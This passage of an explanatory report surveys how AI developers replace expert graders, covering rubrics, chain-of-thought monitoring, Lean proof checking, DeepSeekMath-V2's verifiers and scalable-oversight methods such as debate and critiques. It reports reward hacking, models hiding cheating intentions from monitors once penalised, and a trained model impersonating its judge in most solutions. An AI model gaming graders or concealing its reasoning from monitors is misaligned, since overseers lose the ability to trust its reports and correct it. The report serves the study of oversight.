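$$\beta d \log k$$

Each doubling of the number of stages therefore adds the same gain. If each stage needs 2,000 15-minute comparisons, going from one stage to two takes 500 more expert hours, while going from four to eight takes 2,000 more for the same gain. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested. How far a model can safely move for a given number of comparisons is still a research question, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses.

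A developer can also stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop that needs neither experts nor other graders. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric requires, the gap between the two probabilities narrows. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas GPT-4o-mini's scores gave no reason to stop. But the signal can't detect a fault that the rubric doesn't cover, and stopping early gives up any improvement from further training with a better grader.

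### Changing the rubric or adding graders

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. In tests on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised scores from a stronger automated grader by up to 3 percent on the hard HealthBench questions and 7 percent on a set of research questions. The method takes no expert time, so even small gains are worth having. But the reward still regularly includes every criterion, and dropout can't penalise advice to hide the brother's stay if the rubric never mentions it.

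Other methods add missing penalties or checks. Chen and colleagues describe DR Tulu, a research model whose developers had new penalties generated whenever they detected a new form of reward hacking during training. They also describe StitchCUDA, which combines a rubric with a check that the program really runs, so an answer that only looks good earns nothing. Checking that a program runs requires no expert, but tax advice has no equivalent check, so an adviser would have to decide whether each new penalty is fair and how large it should be. At half an hour per rubric, 1,000 rubrics would take another 500 hours.

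With several graders, experts only need to spend time checking that the graders' errors differ. Suppose three graders have the same error rates as the one in the hard tax example, and an attempt must pass all three. If their errors are independent, less than 2 percent of the rewards go to wrong answers, but that share is still about three-quarters if half of the wrong answers each grader passes are also passed by both of the others.

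The second case looks more realistic. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two graders of a different design, which return probabilities without explanations. When those two graders made their most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict more than 85 percent of the time, compared with about half if the errors had been independent. Passing uncertain verdicts on to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even with the cut-offs chosen in hindsight. The study used fixed answers, whereas a model in training would be drawn towards the errors that the graders share.

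The evidence is better for using a stronger grader than for using a panel. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger grader stopped the share of wrong credits from growing and roughly halved the decline in overall quality. The cost is mostly computing. Grading a million attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $133,000, which would pay for about 1,200 expert hours at Mercor's average rate. On a long run with many attempts per question, spending part of that money on better rubrics may help more, since the stronger grader still rewarded answers that were worse overall.

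### Keeping the reasoning away from the grader

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can search that text for signs of cheating, unless training has taught the model to leave such signs out. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often stated plainly that they intended to cheat, and that another model could flag these statements. When OpenAI penalised such reasoning, most of the cheating continued but the model hid its intentions.

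On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, that graders should penalise attempts to exploit the test, and that both AI agents and people should review the training tasks.

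OpenAI hasn't always managed to follow the first rule. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* recounts that graders saw the reasoning in some earlier training runs. OpenAI's analysis found no sign that this made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. One accident without visible damage is weak evidence that the practice is safe, particularly if longer or more direct pressure on the reasoning has a greater effect. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company now tests during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour.

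Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader preserves that reasoning as a second source of evidence about how the model earned its reward. This takes no expert time, but it doesn't make the grader more accurate, and the grader can't notice when a model reaches the right figure through bad reasoning that never appears in the answer. Software can search the reasoning across millions of attempts, but a person who knows the field still has to decide whether an ambiguous flagged attempt is a clever shortcut or a cheat.

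## Where has expert grading already been replaced?

Developers have gone furthest in replacing expert graders for computer programs and mathematical proofs, because software can check these mechanically. In other areas, a model judges the work, and people supply its principles, its training examples or a final check on its verdicts.

### Programs and proof checkers

A test suite grades a program by running it, and a proof checker grades a proof by confirming that every step follows logically. Length and a confident tone don't affect either grade. A formal proof covers every case, but a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of, and the audits described earlier found many suites that fail good programs or pass incomplete ones.

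Many AI developers use Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. If Lean accepts a proof that has no gaps and adds no assumptions, the theorem is true exactly as the code states it. But the code may not state what its author meant. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. Lean would accept a proof that it does, and training would reward the program until somebody noticed that the statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

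Such mistakes are common even when people write the statements carefully. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that a team translated into Lean and reviewed by hand. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50. Another seven translations were correct, but the published theorems were false as written because the papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team checked the models' findings and fixed the problems before release. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 formal statements, has had 511 corrections of this kind, or about one for every seven statements.

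The models found errors that human reviewers missed, so checking formal statements is becoming partly automated. People still wrote the statements and decided whether each reported error was real.

Once a formal statement is correct, software can grade any number of attempts to prove it. On Lean's public leaderboard, each new problem is carefully reviewed before it enters the benchmark, and software checks the solutions. By 2 October 2026 the best system had proved 40 of the 50 journal theorems. In the cost formula used earlier, a proof checker removes the hours for calibration but not the hours for each task, because somebody has to write and review every formal statement.

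### The 722 manuscripts

Proof checkers help less when a model writes proofs faster than anyone translates them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) notes that they include claimed solutions to many prominent open problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

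Techno-Science reports in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, some 216 are left for people to check. If a specialist needs 20 hours for each, checking them would take more than 4,300 hours, compared with about 650 hours of ChatGPT Pro to produce the results. Each result also needs a checker who knows that area of mathematics.

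OpenAI published its results without waiting for this checking. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts detected the error.

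The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the total, but this is a lower bound on the error rate because specialists had barely begun to read the rest. By late November, Infobae had reported further corrections, some of them to errors that had invalidated a manuscript's conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean version.

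Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new, interesting or clearly explained, so an expert still has to judge that. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant, and only one had been verified in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of these texts, he would probably have deleted them.

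Human checking was more thorough when there were fewer results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of ten results, says that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. In February, when OpenAI released attempts at ten research problems, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The October release postponed much of that review until after publication rather than replacing it.

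OpenAI was more cautious with its most ambitious recent claim. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists examine it. They say they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it.

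Models can also check proofs that have no Lean version. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof, and OSVerify found a major error that an AI reviewer had missed. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

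An AI reviewer's failure to find errors is therefore weak evidence that a proof is right, at least for the ordinary reviewers in this example. OSVerify did better, but a few case studies can't show how often it misses errors or flags sound arguments. Here it gave experts specific errors to confirm.

### When the checked proof isn't the written one

A paper can come with a valid Lean proof and still contain a wrong argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple example. The theorem is that

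$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative for $x \ge -1$. This is true, because $p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$. The written proof they supplied used the wrong factorisation, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, where $p$ is actually 1. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to turn this argument into Lean code. It returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation. Lean had confirmed the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

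They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time, which would settle one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and it published Lean code alongside the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a solution by the first $m+4$ derivatives of the input:

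$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

The closest result in the Lean code needs $m+5$ derivatives, so it is weaker. The paper and the code also give different bounds for an estimate involving pressure, using different arguments.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times that the Lean code probably contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. The written proof therefore needs ordinary expert review, even if the theorem is settled.

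Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will stop. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translations of real papers go wrong. Models can also help find mismatches. When asked whether the lemma matched its Lean version, GPT-6 Astra found the missing derivative in under four minutes, although the mathematicians had told it where to look.

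How much such mismatches matter for training depends on what the developer wants to teach. If the model writes Lean code directly, the reward is sound as long as the theorem is stated correctly. But if the model writes proofs in English and is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a second model's translation, the wrong argument about $p(x)$ would earn full marks because the translator had repaired it. The same would be true of any flawed proof of a true theorem that the translator could fix. Grading the English argument requires a reader, and the remaining cases are attempts to use a model as that reader.

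### Feedback from models

Anthropic's Constitutional AI was an early large-scale method for replacing human verdicts with a model's. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model answered harmful requests, then used written principles to criticise and rewrite its answers. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one according to a principle, and Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices.

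In this training, a model replaced people in labeling answers as harmful or harmless. People still wrote the 16 principles and made the comparisons that taught the reward model which answers were helpful.

A Google team tested a similar replacement in *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). They took a model fine-tuned on example summaries and trained one version further on AI feedback and another on human feedback. People preferred the AI-feedback version's summaries to the starting model's 71 percent of the time, and the human-feedback version's 73 percent of the time, which is practically a tie. Both projects replaced work that ordinary raters could do without professional training, so they provide little evidence about replacing a physician or tax adviser.

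Laboratories now give the grading model more than a general principle. DeepSeek has its model grade its own attempts against rubrics. A survey by You and colleagues covers graders that gather evidence before reaching a verdict, for example by rerunning code, opening the files that an AI agent changed or comparing a recommended dose with current prescribing information. Such a grader could look up whether parliament had abolished the designer's deduction, which an adviser would otherwise have to check. But when You and colleagues compared five of these graders on three benchmarks, the gains were uneven.

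### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used experts' grades to train an automated grader for mathematical proofs, and later had software produce the training grades as well. Grading relied on a single general rubric rather than an answer key for each problem. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1 point, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0.

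The team collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs. DeepSeek then trained a grader, the *verifier*, to read a proof, list its faults and predict the experts' score. If the experts gave a proof the score $s$ and the verifier predicted $s'$, the verifier's reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

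provided that its output had the right format.

The verifier could earn this reward in full without finding a proof's real error. If the experts gave a proof 0 because of an error in its third step, the verifier could invent a fault in the fifth step and still predict 0. To prevent this, experts also scored the quality of the verifier's fault lists. DeepSeek used these scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the verifier's score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's quality score, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero.

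The average quality of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that gave the 0.96 had also supplied part of the reward. Expert scores on a new sample would have been better evidence.

DeepSeek next trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the main reward. The model also had to grade its own proof. Its total reward was

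$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ measures how closely the model's own score matches the verifier's, multiplied by the quality of its self-assessment. The table gives some examples, with a quality of 1 for an honest self-assessment and 0 for one that hides the faults.

| Proof, according to the verifier | What the model claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|
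| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Correct | 0.38 |
| Fatal error | Fatal error | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Correct | 0 |

The model therefore gets a higher reward for reporting an error than for hiding it, and the highest for fixing it before finishing. This incentive works only for errors the verifier can find, because if the verifier misses a fatal error, a confident claim that the proof is correct gets the full 1.00.

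As the proofs improved, the verifier had to be retrained on harder examples, whose subtler errors took experts longer to find. DeepSeek first had the verifier analyse each proof several times and gave its findings to the experts, who could then check reported faults instead of searching for them. Critique methods in scalable oversight also rely on it being easier to check a reported fault than to find one.

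DeepSeek then automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier analyses a proof $n$ times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it $m$ times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score. If no analysis reports a genuine fault, the proof receives a 1. Any other proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

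Repetition helps because a single analysis often misses an error. If each analysis finds the error with probability $p$, and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one finds it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.2 and $n$ = 16, this is 97 percent. More analyses also mean more false alarms. If each analysis has a 5 percent chance of reporting a nonexistent fault in a correct proof, 16 analyses have a 56 percent chance of producing at least one such report. If the meta-verifier rejects 90 percent of these false reports, that chance falls to about 8 percent.

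The calculation fails for errors that the verifier never detects. Even sixteen analyses will miss such an error, and the proof will get a 1. The next verifier will then learn from that label to accept the proof. More computing can't correct such mistakes, so experts would have to look for them among the proofs that passed.

According to Shao and colleagues, the automatic process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. They say quality checks showed that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no figure for the agreement. They also don't say how many experts took part or how many proofs those experts graded, so readers can't calculate how many hours the method saved or how large an expert sample another field would need.

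Experts returned to judge the finished model. For hard competition problems, DeepSeek kept a pool of candidate proofs and refined them until one passed all 64 analyses, or for at most 16 rounds. Experts assessed the best proofs and found that the model had fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the top human score was 90.

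These results are the best evidence for the method, because experts, rather than the verifier, judged the proofs. The fully solved problems all had proofs that passed the 64 analyses, and on the other problems the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. But there were only 24 problems, and DeepSeek chose the experts. The paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is less convincing, because the verifier used in DeepSeek's training did the grading.

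Proofs also suit this method unusually well. Mathematicians can normally settle a disagreement about a step, so the experts' early grades reflect a standard that doesn't change from one problem to the next. Tax advisers may never agree about the brother's two nights, and a verifier trained on their grades would learn whichever reading was more common among them. The meta-verifier would then confirm that reading.

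### Research without a grader

In research, too, models can work without expert grading when a number defines success. The AI agents that Anthropic presented in August 2026 as automated alignment researchers had measurable targets, so a score could show whether an idea had worked. People had to choose those targets, and a poorly chosen target would mislead the agents just as a faulty answer key would.

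Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In two case studies, agents worked on research questions, and the people who had done the original research judged the results and rejected them. Two cases can't establish how often this would happen. But an open-ended question has no target score that could have exposed the problem without those researchers, and deciding whether a finding answered the question was part of their work.

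### Raters who lost their jobs

If automated graders were replacing people, generalist raters should lose work first, because they compare everyday answers without specialist knowledge. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had dismissed about 500 people who labelled data for its chatbot, Grok. The company told them it was cutting back general roles and expanding its team of specialists. This is a shift from one kind of human grader to another, consistent with the strong demand for experts described earlier.

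The evidence for replacement by software is more direct at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. Wired's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025) reported that the company had dismissed more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. This shows an intention to replace the raters, but not that the system was already doing their work when they were dismissed. The dismissals also came during a dispute over pay and conditions.

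Other job losses are harder to interpret. A consultant for the Russian company Yandex told bianet that his team of 30 had learned by email that their two-year project was over. He didn't say software had taken over the work. Such projects can also end because the client has enough data or has run out of money, so counting dismissals is a poor way to measure how much grading has been automated.

| Case | What grades the work | What people still supplied |
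|---|---|---|
| Lean proofs | A proof checker | Formal statements, and a check that they say what was meant |
| Programming tasks | A test suite | The tests, and a check that they fit the task |
| Constitutional AI | A model that applies written principles | 16 principles, and comparisons of helpfulness |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A verifier and a meta-verifier | The rubric, early grades for proofs and fault lists, quality checks, and grades for the final competition proofs |
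| Anthropic's automated researchers | Progress towards a measurable target | The choice of target |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean, for about 42 percent of the main results | Review of the remaining proofs, and judgments of novelty, importance and clarity |
| OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof | Five physicists | The decision whether the proof is convincing enough to release |
| Kirgis and colleagues' research agents | The original researchers | The verdict on whether the results were acceptable |
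| Generalist raters at xAI | Partly specialists | Expert judgments in place of general ones |
| Raters at Google's contractor | Possibly an automated rater in development | Ratings that served as its training data |

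## Can people supervise work that no expert can grade?

Every method described so far relies at some point on a person who can tell good work from bad. But suppose a model writes a 300-page tax plan for a company with branches in 40 countries. No adviser knows the law of all 40, and because the parts of the plan interact, even 40 advisers working together might not be able to tell whether it is sound.

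The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives two reasons for research on scalable oversight: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some of what AI systems do is too complex for people to evaluate. A developer can deal with the first problem by paying for more hours of evaluation, but that may not help with the second and can make a wrong verdict more likely. Suppose a plan contains a mistake that any adviser has a 60 percent chance of overlooking. If 11 advisers review the plan independently and vote, the majority will approve it 75 percent of the time. With 101 advisers, that rises to 98 percent.

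### Is checking easier than doing?

Most proposals rest on the hope that people can check work they couldn't have done. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm them takes less than a minute. Similarly, an adviser who couldn't have devised a plan can look up a provision it relies on.

Checking is much harder when the claim is that something doesn't exist. A single clause in one country's law can show that the plan fails, but confirming that no such clause exists requires searching all 40 tax codes. The same applies to a claim that a program has no hidden flaw. Each step of a long argument can also look plausible while the argument contains an error that the reader has no practical way to find.

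What the checker has to decide also matters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer, so finding a mistake in the reasoning doesn't settle whether the answer is wrong. The checker may then have to solve the problem independently, which removes most of the advantage. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues' finding that human oversight has the most trouble keeping up where tasks are easy to perform but hard to verify.

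One response is to split a hard judgment into smaller ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some of the parts will still be judgment calls that experts disagree on, such as how much weight an experiment deserves. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But small errors add up. If the tax plan depends on 50 separate judgments and an adviser gets each one right 98 percent of the time, her chance of getting all of them right is only 36 percent.

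### Testing on questions that experts can still answer

If nobody can grade the work, nobody can tell whether a method of supervising it has succeeded. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, which researchers call sandwiching. The experimenter chooses questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. The non-experts judge answers with a model's help but without seeing the experts' verdicts. If they agree with the experts, the method has let them supervise work beyond their own knowledge.

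For example, people who know nothing about tax could use a chatbot to grade answers to the designer's question while the adviser's marks stay sealed. The result is easiest to read as the share of the gap that the help closes:

$$\frac{\text{assisted accuracy} - \text{unaided accuracy}}{\text{expert accuracy} - \text{unaided accuracy}}$$

Suppose non-experts are right 55 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with help, while experts are right 95 percent of the time. The method has then closed half the gap between non-experts and experts. Bowman and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind in 2022, using question answering.

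Sandwiching can test any of the methods below, but it needs experts to supply the ground truth, so a good result applies directly only to work that experts can grade. Using that result as evidence about the 40-country plan means assuming that the method will still work when the model knows far more than any expert and may make kinds of mistakes that experts have never seen.

### Critiques that a person can check

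A critique model reads a piece of work and lists its faults, so a person only has to check each reported fault. DeepSeekMath-V2 used this approach when it gave experts the verifier's findings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the early evidence. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues found the same for computer code. The critique models also reported faults that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues observed that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise, so developers can't assume that critiques will improve as fast as the work they check.

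Elasky and colleagues tested critiques with current models. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its solution without a critic.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's macro F1 with a critic |
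|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

In the three successful pairings, the judge passed wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For training, this is more useful than rejecting fewer correct solutions, because passing wrong ones teaches a model bad habits.

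The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without verifying it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. They propose checking both conditions before using a critic, but testing whether the critic is better than the judge requires problems with known answers.

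The strong model and the critic could also reply to each other, but the replies made no measurable difference. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit and took less work.

### Debate with human judges

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner, which gets the reward in training. One debater might claim that the 40-country plan is legal, and the other might reply that a clause of Portuguese law rules it out. The judge then only has to read that clause instead of 300 pages. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

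Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text they couldn't see. The same year, a team led by Kenton tested judges without that disadvantage and found a smaller, less consistent benefit. Some of the gain in Khan's study probably came from debaters quoting passages the judges needed.

The usual comparison, with "consultancy", also favoured debate. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the experimenter assigns it the wrong answer half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many human errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A model might mislead people less often if it could argue for the answer it would have given anyway, as Elasky and colleagues allowed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for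 Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead selects questions on which strong models disagree without being told to.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The experiments involved 507 people in total, about half of whom began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

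After reading a debate, people chose the correct statement 57.6 percent of the time, up from 41.3 percent before. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but final accuracy was still low. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would give the 57.6 percent a margin of error of about 10 points, so the group may have been no better than chance after the debate. If everyone had guessed at random instead of reading, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3 to about 50 percent, which is more than half of the reported gain.

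When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Confident judges were also right more often, and three-quarters of the verdicts given with at least 85 percent confidence were correct. A developer could use only those verdicts, but this would discard more than 70 percent of the total and reward models for making people overconfident.

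Debates didn't reliably make automated judges more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Discussion among judges could also lower accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. When they could disagree, a judge that was alone in being right switched to the others' answer 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge that was alone in being wrong switched 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges switched more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

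### When the better speaker wins

Rhetoric can move human judges towards either side of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote only one side's speeches, adding jargon, logical fallacies, length or an early framing of the case. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

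The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. A side that would otherwise win half the time would win nearly 59 percent of the time with the rewriting. All four techniques seemed to help, but the study had too few participants to confirm the effect of any one of them.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six automated judges, so the average overstates the effect of a random piece of rhetoric. But this selection is realistic for training, because reinforcement learning also favors whatever wins. The study doesn't show what happens when both sides use such techniques. The effects might cancel out, or the techniques might obscure the evidence so much that the judge has to guess.

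### Training models to debate

Most debate experiments use models that are already trained, so they can't show whether debate resists reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary training on AI feedback, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour.

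In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was $1 - r$, so the model learned both to solve problems and to attack solutions. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to deceive the judge. About 30 percent of the way through training, around 90 percent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy took longer to peak but stayed there.

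| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the final answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between an AI judge and an answer key. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the stable result matters more. A developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy begins to fall, so it wouldn't know when to stop the ordinary version.

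The success depended on restricting the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues consider this the default outcome. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Even with these limits, the critic learned to exploit ambiguously worded problems, and telling it to confirm correct solutions did not change how it eventually learned to behave.

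Another experiment casts doubt on the assumption that truth has an advantage. Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant defending or attacking the solution. The critic learned slowly. The same model could learn to recognise correct solutions when trained to do so, so it evidently found this easier than persuading a weaker judge of the truth.

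### Strong students of weak teachers

In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor labels answers and a stronger model trains on those labels, in the hope that it will outperform its supervisor. In 2023, Burns and colleagues used a weaker model as a stand-in for people and found that its labels could bring out abilities in a stronger model.

Whether this works depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes. Suppose a trainee adviser marks 1,000 tax answers and gets 20 percent of them wrong through random slips. A strong model that already knows much about tax may learn to grade more accurately than she does, because the real rules fit her marks better than any other pattern. But if all her errors come from forgetting to count the months in which the designer used the room, that omission is part of the pattern, and the model can learn it too. Experts who grade work beyond their ability are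 likely to make many systematic errors like this. The experimenter again needs correct labels to measure how much more accurate the model is than its teacher.

A chain of supervisors might cover a larger difference in ability. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the supervisor has rating $E_G$ at a game and its opponent has rating $E_H$, the supervisor wins with probability

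$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins ten games out of eleven on average. A chain of supervision, in which each supervisor oversees a stronger system, succeeds only if the supervisor wins at every step, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are easier to win, but covering the same gap takes more of them, which adds chances to fail.

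Suppose the final model is 800 points stronger in general ability than the first supervisor, and each point of general ability adds one point at the game. The table compares a game that favours neither side with one that gives supervisors a 400-point advantage.

| Steps in the chain | Success, no head start | Success, 400-point head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
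| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

A chain helps only if supervising is easier than evading supervision at equal ability. This is the hope about checking again, in numerical form.

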